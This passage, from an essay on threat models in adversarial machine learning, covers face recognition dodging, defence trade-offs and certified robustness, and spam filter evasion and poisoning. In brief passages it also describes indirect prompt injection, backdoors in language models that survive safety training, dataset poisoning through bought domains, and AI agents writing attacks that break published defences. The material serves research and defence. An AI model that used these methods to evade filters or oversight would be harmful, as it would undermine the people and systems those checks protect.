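Other people can therefore help the attacker, as the pirate's viewers do, or hinder the attacker, as a guard does. They can also be neutral, like the people who come across the intimate pictures. The attacker needs them only to recognise the victim.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case in which the attacker needed an indistinguishable change. Subtlety often helps, because the attacker can deny the attack or keep using it for longer before anyone notices, but an attacker who can't manage it can usually make a more visible change instead. Artists who alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them come closer to needing an indistinguishable change, since they presumably want buyers to see the same picture. But that is poisoning,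 and a faint visible change would reduce the picture's quality somewhat without defeating the purpose.

The defences against tiny changes are nevertheless designed for something like the indistinguishable case. The attacker can change an image x to x + δ, as long as the size of δ, by some numerical measure, stays below a small limit ε. Such measures are poor guides to what people notice. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it counts as a large change.

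Gilmer and colleagues tested how much the constraint matters by attacking the leading defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, a defence nobody had yet broken within its own limit on δ. They changed only the background and left the digit legible, as a content-preserving attacker would, and every attack succeeded. They also drew a line at a random angle across each image. This requires no knowledge of the model, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error. Carlini and colleagues agree that the small-change rule matches real threats poorly, but they still find it useful because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

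### Opposite errors from one camera

Someone attacking a face recognition system may want to avoid being recognised (*dodging*) or to be taken for someone else (*impersonation*). *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) compares dodging to untargeted attacks and impersonation to targeted ones.

A typical face recognition system turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, scores how similar any two lists are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A camera at the entrance to an office building might use a threshold of 0.7 both to open the door for employees and to alert the guards to banned people. A banned visitor wants to score below 0.7 against their own stored photograph, while an intruder wants to score at least 0.7 against an employee's.

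Raising the threshold to 0.8 would make things harder for the intruder and easier for the banned visitor, and lowering it would do the reverse. Which setting is more secure depends on which of the two you are worried about. The building's owner could set a separate threshold for each list, but would then have to decide how many employees to lock out by mistake and how many innocent visitors to stop.

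Impersonation and dodging correspond only roughly to targeted and untargeted attacks. If a model has to pick one name for each face, anyone it takes for someone else has also dodged recognition. But a system with a threshold can match one face to two people, so an intruder might open the door as an employee and still set off the alert under their own name. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) defines the two aims separately and proposes a way to alter pictures to achieve both.

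Both attackers may also have several faces to choose from. In one scenario in Gilmer and colleagues, a group of banned people wants to get any one member into a restricted area. The guards don't know their faces, but they watch for suspicious behaviour and make sure everyone's face is visible. The group can send whoever is easiest to disguise. Similarly, the intruder at the office door can pass as any employee. If an undisguised stranger had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching each employee, independently of the others, the chance of matching someone in a company of 500 would be about 5 per cent.

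Real attacks on face recognition often aim at money. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes, or other people's pictures and videos to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently during the pandemic. Passing the face check was only a step towards a payment, so an agency could also have stopped some of these people later, for instance by checking who owned the bank account.

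Dodging can also protect privacy. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that researchers studying make-up that fools face recognition have mostly treated it as a means of impersonation, but that people could also wear it to avoid recognition. Someone who wears it to stop a shop from tracking them is an attacker in the shop's threat model, but in the wearer's threat model the shop is the attacker and the asset is information about where the wearer has been.

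### Who can be the attacker

The word "attacker" means anyone who acts against what the analyst has chosen to protect, and it implies no moral judgement. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, mention free tools that artists can use to poison image-training data to protect their copyright, and warn that malicious users could do harm with the same tools.

An *outsider* has no account on the system and can only influence it through the content it takes in, such as web pages, emails or road signs. A *user* can send it requests directly. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction for prompt injection. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the main user, while in indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the main user is often the victim. The two need different defences, because training a model to obey its user and ignore instructions in documents helps against an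 outsider but does nothing against a user with bad intentions.

*Suppliers* provide the data, software or trained models that developers build on. A malicious supplier could offer a model with a *backdoor*, which makes it misbehave only when an input contains a secret trigger. Researchers have found that some backdoors survive further training by the buyer, even training meant to make the model safe. An outsider can also become a supplier quite cheaply. Publishers distribute some large training sets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content.

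*Insiders* already have permissions that others would have to steal. In the system Papernot and colleagues describe for detecting intrusions on a company's network, an insider may have access to the model that separates attacks from normal traffic, whereas an eavesdropper sees only the traffic. A limit on queries slows down a user who is trying to reconstruct a model from its answers, but it doesn't affect an employee who can copy the weights.

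The *operator* can also be the attacker. For example, a photo-storage company might promise to use face recognition only to sort its customers' albums, then sell advertisers a record of who appears with whom. Encrypting the photographs on the company's servers would not prevent this, because the company holds the keys. Vetting its staff would not help either, because they would be doing their jobs. Since the company controls the measures that are supposed to protect its customers, they would have to rely on the law, keep their photographs elsewhere, or alter the faces before uploading them.

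Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy fits this case awkwardly. It defines misuse as getting around restrictions the system's owner has imposed, so an owner who drops a restriction is not misusing the system by this definition. An analyst could call the sale of customers' data a privacy compromise, but only after deciding that the threat model covers harm to the customers as well as to the company.

### Searches with bad incentives

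People can be attackers, and an AI system with aims of its own might be one too. It is less clear whether an automatic search counts as an attacker if it has no aims and nobody started it with bad intentions.

Suppose a lender's software generates 10,000 versions of an advert by varying the wording at random, and 2,000 of them happen to give a false impression of the interest rate. A model that reviews adverts approves all the honest versions and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the misleading ones, which makes 20. The software then tests the 8,020 approved versions, and the lender runs only the one that gets the most clicks. If false impressions attract clicks, that advert will probably be one of the 20, even though the model caught 99 per cent of the misleading versions and nobody set out to deceive anyone.

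Vassilev and colleagues would not count this as an attack, because they define violations of integrity and availability as deliberate interference. Gilmer and colleagues take a wider view, describing vulnerability to adversarial inputs as an instance of Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. That can happen whether or not they want the measure to fail.

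Carlini and colleagues give a reason to analyse a system as if it had an attacker even when it has none. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. Imagining an attacker who looks for failures on purpose can reveal how bad the worst case is. The lender's software in effect looks for failures too, because its incentives reward them.

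It makes sense to treat the search as an attacker when predicting how the reviewing model will fail. Unlike random noise, the lender's software would run again after any improvement to the model and find whatever errors remained. An analyst can describe it in the usual terms of goal (clicks), knowledge (black-box) and capability (10,000 attempts). The comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do about the search, because there is no culprit to ban or prosecute unless the lender's staff notice that the winning advert is misleading and leave it running. The most direct remedy is to have the software select for something else, such as clicks from customers who don't later complain.

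## Why a security claim needs both: the argument and its objections

Once an analyst has named a system and an attacker's goal, it is possible to say whether an attack has succeeded. The argument for requiring both goes further, and holds that nobody can assess a claim of security that leaves either of them out. It has five steps:

1. To call a system secure is to say that some attacker will fail to reach some goal.
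2. A defence that makes one attacker fail can make it easier for another to succeed, so a system does not have a single level of security that every defence raises.
3. If a claim leaves the system and the goal open, no experiment can show that it is false.
4. People should be able to test a security claim before they rely on it.
5. A security claim must therefore name both the system and the attacker's goal.

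Few people would dispute the opening definition, which is close to the one cryptographers use. The steps about testing and about conflicting defences need more support.

A scientific claim has to be open to refutation by experiment. Carlini and colleagues observe that without a threat model, claims about defences are often either impossible or trivial to refute. Suppose a company announces that its image filter is "robust", and a critic gets a banned picture past it by turning the picture upside down. The company can reply that it never meant rotated pictures, and it can say something similar about whatever the critic tries next. If the company instead meant that nothing could defeat the filter, the critic could refute the claim at once by tampering with the model's weights.

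Several research papers proposed detectors for adversarial images without making clear whether the attacker would know about the detector and design new images to evade it. Carlini and Wagner later designed such images and got past many of the detectors. A detector that fails this test might still catch attackers who settle on a method before the defender trains on examples of it, but the papers had not specified which situation they covered. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this cycle of claim and refutation.

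A stated threat model also limits which attacks can refute a security claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence is meant to withstand changes up to a certain size, a critic has to break it with changes no larger than that. Breaking it with some other kind of change is still worth publishing, because it may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

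A claim can be tested without specifying what outcome the attacker wants in the world. For example, "No change of 16 brightness steps or fewer per pixel will alter this model's label" is testable with no reference to anyone's aims, because it includes a system (the model) and a definition of success (a different label). We need the attacker's real goal to show that the claim is relevant to security. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that a security claim should matter to somebody who has something to protect.

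### Image classifiers and small changes

Research on image classifiers is a good test case because the claims were precise and other researchers checked them. Ordinary training aims at a small average loss, E[ℓ(h(x), y)]. A defence against small changes δ aims instead at a small *worst-case* loss:

E[ max ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ], where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each image, the attacker picks the permitted change that makes ℓ largest, and E averages the results over the images. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of images the attacker can make the model mislabel. The size ‖δ‖ is often the largest change to any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the limit is 16, the attacker may make every pixel up to 16 steps lighter or darker.

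In *adversarial training*, an algorithm searches for a damaging change to each training image, and the developers train the model to label the altered images correctly. They use a similar search to test the result. Researchers usually can't compute the most damaging change exactly, so they report the model's accuracy on the worst changes their search found. If the search is weak, the defence looks stronger than it is.

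Many defences were weaker than they looked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed white-box security without a proof. Attacks usually search for a model's mistakes by following its *gradient*, which shows how to adjust each pixel slightly to increase the model's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless but left the mistakes in place, so an attacker could find them by other means. Researchers then began to attack their own defences more carefully before publishing, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated thirteen more, even though their designers had already tried attacks tailored to them.

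*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts over 50 published defences broken by adaptive attacks, while Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over 30. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that such attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can carry them out by giving an agent the paper and code for a defence and having it write the attack. On 51 implementations of real defences, the best agent succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Another agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time on those, but 75 per cent of the time on 24 simplified versions written for teaching. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

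*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes resistance to small changes as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

This record supports the step about testing. Other researchers could refute these defences because the designers had said which changes the attacker could make, and vaguer claims would have been much harder to refute. But a claim can be precise without being about anybody's security, since Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who was limited to small changes.

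### Defences that help another attacker

A digit-recognition defence had withstood many attempts to break it by changing each pixel by up to 30 per cent of the brightness range. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0 per cent by changing only the background, which they defined as pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel, so the digit itself stayed intact.

Raising the limit ε would not have fixed this. The background changes were so large that any limit that allowed them would also allow an attacker to turn one digit into another. The rule would then require the model to give a 3 and an 8 the same label.

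Other defences make a different attacker's work easier. Gilmer and colleagues describe a *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. They cite eleven papers whose defences increased the error on ordinary images. If a defence raises that error from 2 to 6 per cent, an attacker who submits images at random will need about 17 tries on average instead of 50.

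Defenders may not have to accept this trade-off. For one artificial dataset, some of the same researchers proved that a model's ordinary errors limit how well it can resist small changes, so it could become much more resistant only by making fewer ordinary errors. On that dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model was wrong on fewer than one input in 100 million. Nobody had shown an equally tight link for real images, and most of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did not reduce ordinary error on image datasets.

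A defence for one system can also help someone attack another. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a classifier on images paired with altered versions of themselves, and penalised it for scoring the two versions differently. They then used the trained classifier to design altered images that reduced the accuracy of another team's defended model to 47.1 per cent, from the 66.6 per cent that team had reported. Whether security had improved therefore depended on the system being assessed, since the new classifier was, by its designers' measurements, harder to attack than earlier ones but also made the other team's model easier to attack.

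### How common attacks have to be

If a defence adds ordinary errors and removes errors under attack, whether to use it depends on how often attacks happen. Let p be the share of inputs that come from attackers. Let Δe be the ordinary error that the defence adds and Δa the error under attack that it removes. Adopting the defence changes the overall error rate by

(1 − p)Δe − pΔa

The defence is worth having if this is negative, so that pΔa is larger than (1 − p)Δe. The two are equal at the break-even share

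p* = Δe / (Δe + Δa)

Suppose the defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by 4 percentage points and lowers it on attackers' inputs by 50. Then p* is 4/54, or about 7.4 per cent. If 74 of 1,000 inputs come from attackers, the defence causes about 37 extra errors on the 926 ordinary inputs and prevents 37 on the other 74.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a break-even share of 7.1 per cent from Kannan and colleagues for the classifier trained on pairs of images. Under the strongest attacks in that paper, an undefended classifier was right 0.7 per cent of the time and the defended one 27.9 per cent, so Δa is about 27 points. For the break-even share to be 7.1 per cent, the defence must have lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2 points. Both numbers are roughly half those in the example above, but the break-even share depends only on their ratio. The same comparison included a third classifier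 with plain adversarial training. It made fewer ordinary errors than the one trained on pairs and resisted attacks better than the undefended one, but it was not the best choice of the three at any share of attacks.

The 7.1 per cent figure held for only four months. Kannan and colleagues had let their attacks take at most ten steps in search of a damaging change. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) allowed up to 1,000 steps under the same limit on the size of the change. The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, and the attacker got the label they wanted 98.6 per cent of the time. An undefended classifier did about equally badly, so Δa is close to zero and p* is close to 100 per cent. The defence would therefore not be worth using even if nearly every input were an attack.

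Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models released with the code, but Kannan and colleagues told them that the published results came from other, unreleased models. The new attack is therefore strong evidence against the method but does not strictly refute the 27.9 per cent figure. Kannan and colleagues had also written that realistic attackers would probably use other methods, and that their defence was not yet enough to secure a real system.

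In that case, the attacker's persistence changed but the aim and permitted changes did not. A different kind of attacker also changes the answer. Suppose the figures of 4 and 50 points hold for attackers who make small changes, but some attackers submit ordinary images and wait for a mistake. Against them, the defence only adds 4 points of error.

| Who attacks | Error under attack that the defence removes | Share of attacks needed to break even |
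|---|---|---|
| All make small changes | 50 points | 7.4% |
| Half make small changes, half submit ordinary images | 23 points | 14.8% |
| One in five makes small changes, the rest submit ordinary images | 6.8 points | 37% |
| All submit ordinary images | −4 points | No share is enough |

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error under attack is c times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes Δe / (Δe + cΔa). With c at 100, the figures of 4 and 50 points give less than 0.1 per cent. Someone who uses a classifier to sort holiday photographs might set c near 1, while a bank that uses one to read cheques would set it far higher. The attacker's goal therefore affects the result through both the methods the attacker will use and the damage a success would do. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable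 if attacks are very rare and errors under attack do little harm.

The formula has its own weakness because it treats p as fixed. Attackers may give up or switch methods once they meet a defence, so the share of attacks that a defender measures beforehand may change once the defence is in place.

### Assuming the strongest attacker

A defender might hope to avoid these calculations by preparing for the strongest attacker imaginable, since anyone weaker would then fail as well.

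This is standard advice for the attacker's knowledge. Carlini and colleagues extend Kerckhoffs' principle from ciphers to learned models by assuming that the attacker knows every detail of the defence. They allow the defender to keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by sending queries. Random noise generated afresh for each query is acceptable, but a fixed list of numbers added to every output is not, because an attacker who knows the correct output can subtract it from the output they see to recover the list.

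But Kerckhoffs' principle does not cover what the attacker can change or what the attacker wants. With no limits on capability, an attacker could alter the stored weights directly, and no method of training an image classifier would stop that. "Strongest" therefore has to mean strongest within limits that the defender states. Attackers' goals also cannot all be ranked by strength. The intruder and the banned visitor at the office camera need opposite errors, so the owner cannot prepare for both by choosing a threshold for the harder one.

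*Certified* defences come closest to the ideal, because they guarantee that no permitted change, however clever, will alter the model's answer. In one kind, *randomised smoothing*, software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the model label them all and takes a vote. If the winning label is far enough ahead, a small change to the image cannot overturn the result. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winner's share of the vote is A and the runner-up's is B. The answer is then safe within a distance of

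r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, A is 90 per cent and B is 10 per cent, r is about 0.64. The shares come from a finite number of noisy copies, so in practice the software uses cautious estimates of them, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, explain why a robustness certificate is not enough to make a model secure. The certificate guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same for nearby inputs, but not that the answer is right. A model that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, in which case the guarantee applies to the wrong answer. The guarantee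 is also unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates the image.

A certificate can even help an attacker. If it shows that the label stays the same within a distance of 0.64, an attacker can skip that region and search further out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that a company with a "guaranteed" model may see no need for other protection. So even with a proof that covers every strategy, the defender still has to say what the attacker may change, what they can see and what they want.

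Assuming too strong an attacker can also weaken a defence. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a social media site that bans users the first time they upload a forbidden picture. Its attackers get very few tries and have probably never seen the model's weights. If the site accepts more errors on ordinary pictures to resist a white-box attacker, it may do worse against people who simply upload forbidden pictures. This argument depends on most attackers lacking expertise, which may become less true as language models get better at writing attacks.

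### What failing a simple test shows

Carlini and colleagues keep the small-change test because, they argue, a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This reasoning is sound if the realistic attacker can also make those small changes to the same system. A pirate who streams a boxing match can alter every pixel of the video, so a copyright filter that small changes can fool will not stop the pirate. But someone who hangs a printed sign at a junction does not control the pixels that reach the car's classifier, and most of the published sign attacks failed on commercial cars. So one has to know the system and the attacker before concluding anything from a failure on the small-change test.

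Passing a test is even weaker evidence of security. The digit defence passed the small-change test but failed against a random line. Gilmer and colleagues report that the most successful defences against small changes directly optimise the test measure, and that the benefit does not seem to carry over to other threat models.

They propose a different simple test: applying random changes that keep the content, such as background noise. A model that cannot cope with random changes will not cope with an expert who chooses the worst of them. This test can also show only that a model fails, but researchers can measure the result by counting errors, without trusting that a search algorithm has found the worst case.

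### Small changes as basic research

Many people who study small changes are not trying to stop an attacker. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, recorded in the first paper that he partly disagreed with it. He considers work on small changes useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, which may later matter for security. He and two colleagues had introduced the study of small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that its solution would apply more widely.

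Goodfellow also argues that how easy a model is to attack depends on whether its mistakes are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, not simply on the share of all possible inputs it gets wrong. For example, one early method computes a single altered version of each image. These versions are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet most undefended models get them wrong. On this view, a slight rise in ordinary error may be acceptable if it removes mistakes that any attacker could find in seconds. But Goodfellow thinks researchers should approximate the conditions in which people will use the model, including how often an attacker is present, so he too needs a description of who will send the inputs.

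An unsolved research problem does not have to threaten anyone's system, and much of the dispute comes from papers that present one as the other. Rando and colleagues accept both studying real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding as reasons for research, and ask authors to say which is theirs. They would accept a loosely defined attack in a paper about a real vulnerability if the potential harm is clear. For scientific work they prefer formal problems with exact rules. Carlini and colleagues add that a paper needs a threat model even if security is not its motive, because readers must still be able to test its claims. So the objection defends the research well, but it doesn't justify a claim that the research has made a particular system secure.

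*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a blog post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, suggests that so many researchers worked on the abstract problem because it fits into one short equation and needs no knowledge of any particular application. Fixed rules also made results comparable. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* credits this to public leaderboards, which tested every model in the same framework and excluded defences that were hard to evaluate.

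Real goals are much harder to put into an equation. A pirate needs viewers to enjoy the fight, and no formula can tell whether they will. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a function that decides whether a change preserves an image's content, and some of the best measures of similarity between images use neural networks, whose reliability is itself in question. A realistic goal makes a security claim more relevant but can also make it harder to test, even though one reason for naming a goal was to make the claim testable. A defender can ease the problem by having people judge a sample of the altered images, but this test is slower and less exact.

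### Goals that nobody can foresee

Defenders cannot know every goal that an attacker will have, but they can still make true security claims, because a threat model is a condition on the claim rather than a prediction about who will attack. For example, "An attacker who wants free access to the film and can re-record it from a television will not get past this filter" can be true whether or not such an attacker ever appears.

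A security definition can sometimes cover attackers' goals that nobody has thought of. For example, cryptographers require that an encrypted text reveal no function of the message, which protects salaries, playing cards and anything else the message might contain. An equally broad requirement for learned models would be that they never make a mistake, which they cannot meet.

A defender can still get some idea of how a model will fare against an attacker whom nobody foresaw. Gilmer and colleagues suggest sorting the changes that preserve an image's content into families, such as rotations, crops and drawn lines, training on only some of them, and then measuring the model's accuracy on the families left out. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a general defence for images to test it against rotations, shifts and random noise, even if its threat model does not include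 them.

These tests are limited because the defender still has to think of the families, and random examples from a family do less damage than examples an attacker has chosen. A model that handles a thousand random rotations could still fail at an angle that an attacker finds by searching.

### Blind spots

A defender who writes down one attacker goal may stop thinking about others. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used essentially the same rule, which limits the attacker to small changes to an image, while researchers paid little attention to the broader range of changes that preserve an image's content. Naming a threat model did not prevent this narrow focus, and may have contributed to it by giving everyone the same target.

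The classifier trained on pairs of images shows that even a carefully chosen goal can leave some attacks untested. Its designers trained and tested it only against targeted attacks, reasoning that an untargeted attack might do no more than make the model confuse two similar breeds of dog, which hardly matters. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this reasoning suits a paper about an attack, where forcing a chosen label is the harder and more impressive result. They argue that a defence is more convincing if it stops an attacker from causing any wrong label, which is easier to do. When they tried untargeted attacks, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent. They did not count this against the original claim, which had covered only targeted attacks.

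If the designers had not named the goal, the gap would have remained, because they would still have tested only some attacks. Because they stated which attacks they had tested, Engstrom and colleagues could see what was missing and try it. Readers without that expertise might still have taken the headline accuracy as a general measure of safety. A defender can reduce this risk by listing several attacker goals, including opposing ones, and by stating next to the claim which attackers it does not cover. For example, the office with the face recognition camera could report how often intruders get in and how often banned visitors go unnoticed, and add that it has not tested what an employee with access to the stored photographs could do.

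## Spam filters

A spam filter is a classifier that scores each incoming email and moves those above a threshold to a spam folder. Users mark some of their mail as spam or legitimate, and the operator retrains the filter on those labels, perhaps every week. Filtering out a legitimate email can do more harm than letting spam through, because a user can delete an unwanted advert in a second but may never find out about a job offer that lands in the spam folder.

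The usual attacker is a bulk advertiser who wants to reach as many people as possible for as little money as possible. The spammer writes the whole message and can use any wording that still sells the product. The spammer can change the wording and the operator can retrain the filter, so the contest repeats every day. Gilmer and colleagues criticised image research for assuming that attackers can make only small changes, but they exempt some work on spam because there was a realistic reason to limit how many features of a message the attacker could change.

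### A game with costs

Many early filters used *naive Bayes*, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and adds up the evidence for a message x:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

A word more common in spam raises the total, and one more common in legitimate mail lowers it. Spammers soon learned to add words that lower it.

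Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed this contest as a game in which each side weighs its gains and losses. Their filter gains 1 point for each message it sorts correctly. It loses 1 point for each spam message it lets through and L points for each legitimate message it blocks. It should therefore block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + L)/2. If L is 10, the odds must exceed 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85 per cent. If L is 1,000, the probability must exceed about 99.8 per cent.

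In the simplest version of the game, the spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 point for each added word, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. Dalvi and colleagues tested this version on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With L at 10, a naive Bayes filter caught 387 of the spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones, but it caught no spam once the spammer had added the most effective words.

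They then built a filter that works out, for each message, which spam messages an attacker might have disguised to look like it. This filter caught 388 of the disguised messages and blocked no legitimate ones, partly because it was designed on the assumption that spammers disguise their messages. That assumption makes it less likely to block mail that looks like undisguised spam, including a few legitimate messages. A spammer who knew this might get more spam through by not disguising it.

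When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the game over many rounds, the filter's score kept switching between two levels. The filter learned to treat words the spammer used heavily as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after the next round of training the filter treated them as innocent again.

### Finding the good words

The spammer in this game knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, considered that unrealistic and measured what a spammer could do with less knowledge. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other *maximum entropy*, which sets the weight of each word to separate spam from legitimate mail directly. They adjusted both to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. Then they estimated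 how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because real spammers were already padding their messages with random words. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but not in public collections of spam worked much better, and a spammer could find them without contacting the filter.

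A spammer with an account behind the filter could also send test messages. The spammer first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one word at a time and notes which words get the message through. With a longer search, the spammer can rank those words by how much they help.

| What the spammer does | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
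| Guesses from public texts | 112 | 149 |
| Tests words until enough of them work | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Searches for the strongest words | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam on ordinary mail, but a spammer with an account to test it from needed far fewer words to defeat it. Whether the search for those words is worthwhile depends on what the filter protects, so the same filter could be safe at a small company but useless at a large email provider. Lowd and Meek judge that 100,000 tests would be reasonable to get 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

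Retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. In one experiment, the spammer could add up to 100 words to each message from a list of 1,000 strong ones, and the maximum-entropy filter blocked 99.9 per cent less spam than before. After they retrained it on examples of the altered spam, it blocked about as much as it did originally. Retraining works as long as the operator can do it faster than spammers can find new words.

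### What a spammer earns

A spammer doesn't need most messages to get through. The profit from a campaign is

profit = N × d × r × v − C

where N is the number of messages, d the share that the receiving mail servers accept, r the share of accepted messages that lead to a sale, v the revenue per sale and C the cost of the campaign.

In the spring of 2008, researchers measured these quantities by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They altered the links in some of Storm's pharmacy adverts so that anyone who clicked reached a copy of the shop under the researchers' control. The copy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error message when they tried to pay. Over 26 days, Storm's machines received orders to send about 347.6 million of these adverts. Mail servers accepted an estimated 23.8 per cent of them, or 82.7 million. There were 10,522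 visits to the shop, and 28 people tried to buy something, for an average of about $98:

347.6 million × 0.238 × (28 / 82.7 million) × $97.57 ≈ $2,732

The response rate r was therefore about one sale for every 3 million accepted messages. Some of those messages still went to a spam folder, so r reflects filtering as well as readers' lack of interest.

Sending the adverts would have cost more than $25,000 at the reported market price of just under $80 per million messages, so a spammer who hired someone else's network would have lost a lot of money. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were sending adverts for themselves, which would have cost far less. They had watched only about 1.5 per cent of the network, and estimated that the whole network brought in around $7,000 a day. They also warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a small number to generalise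 from.

A filter can therefore make bulk spam unprofitable without catching every message. If it halves the number of adverts that people see, it halves the revenue but leaves the cost unchanged. The formula also shows how the payload constraint affects revenue. For example, padding that doubles the number of adverts in people's inboxes but puts off half the readers earns the spammer nothing extra.

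### Blocking mail that people want

An attacker may also want the filter to block legitimate mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a company that wants to stop rival bids for a contract from reaching the customer. The researchers studied how such an attacker could poison SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by sending emails that the filter would then be trained on.

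The attacker in their experiments controls the text of the attack emails but has little control over the headers, and the victim always labels these emails as spam. Careful labelling doesn't help the victim, because the attack emails really are spam. They do their damage through the legitimate words they contain. If a share a of all spam and a share b of all legitimate mail contain a given word, SpamBayes starts from a score of

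a / (a + b)

for that word, where 0 suggests legitimate mail and 1 suggests spam. Take the word "scaffolding", and suppose that it appears in 18 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.10. If the victim then trains the filter on another 101 spam messages that all contain the word, the score rises to 0.85. (SpamBayes also makes a correction for rare words, which this leaves out.) A builder's next quotation will look much more like spam, although nobody has touched the quotation itself.

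In a *dictionary attack*, each attack email contains a huge list of words, so nearly all legitimate mail is affected. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a research collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. Their attack used 90,000 words from online discussion groups. When attack emails made up 1 per cent of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. That percentage of messages understates the effort because the attack emails were so long. At 2 per cent of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail.

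An attack that makes a filter send legitimate mail to the spam folder can serve two different goals. A saboteur wants people to miss their mail, while a spammer might want them to get so tired of searching the spam folder that they turn the filter off.

The company with the rival bidder would do better with a *focused attack*, which uses only words likely to appear in the rival's message, such as the names of its products and staff. Nelson and colleagues simulated this attack on 20 legitimate messages, using 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000. (They call this 16 per cent of the training mail, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000.) An attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words in a message changed how the filter classified it in 60 per cent of cases. In some of these cases SpamBayes labelled the message "unsure", so whether the customer saw it would depend on where their email program puts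 such messages.

The idea of poisoning a filter this way was already known. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an earlier test in which a poisoned filter blocked more legitimate mail, and a proposal that filters ignore common words because attackers can easily guess them. Ignoring common words would weaken a dictionary attack, but a competitor in the same trade can guess many of the uncommon words too.

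Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One measures how each new message would affect the filter before the filter learns from it. They trained small filters with and without the message and compared how well the two sorted 50 other messages. Each dictionary email made the filter lose at least 6.8 legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam never made it lose more than 4.4. A cut-off between those numbers caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. The test missed the focused attack because the message that attack targets had not yet arrived, so it was not among the 50.

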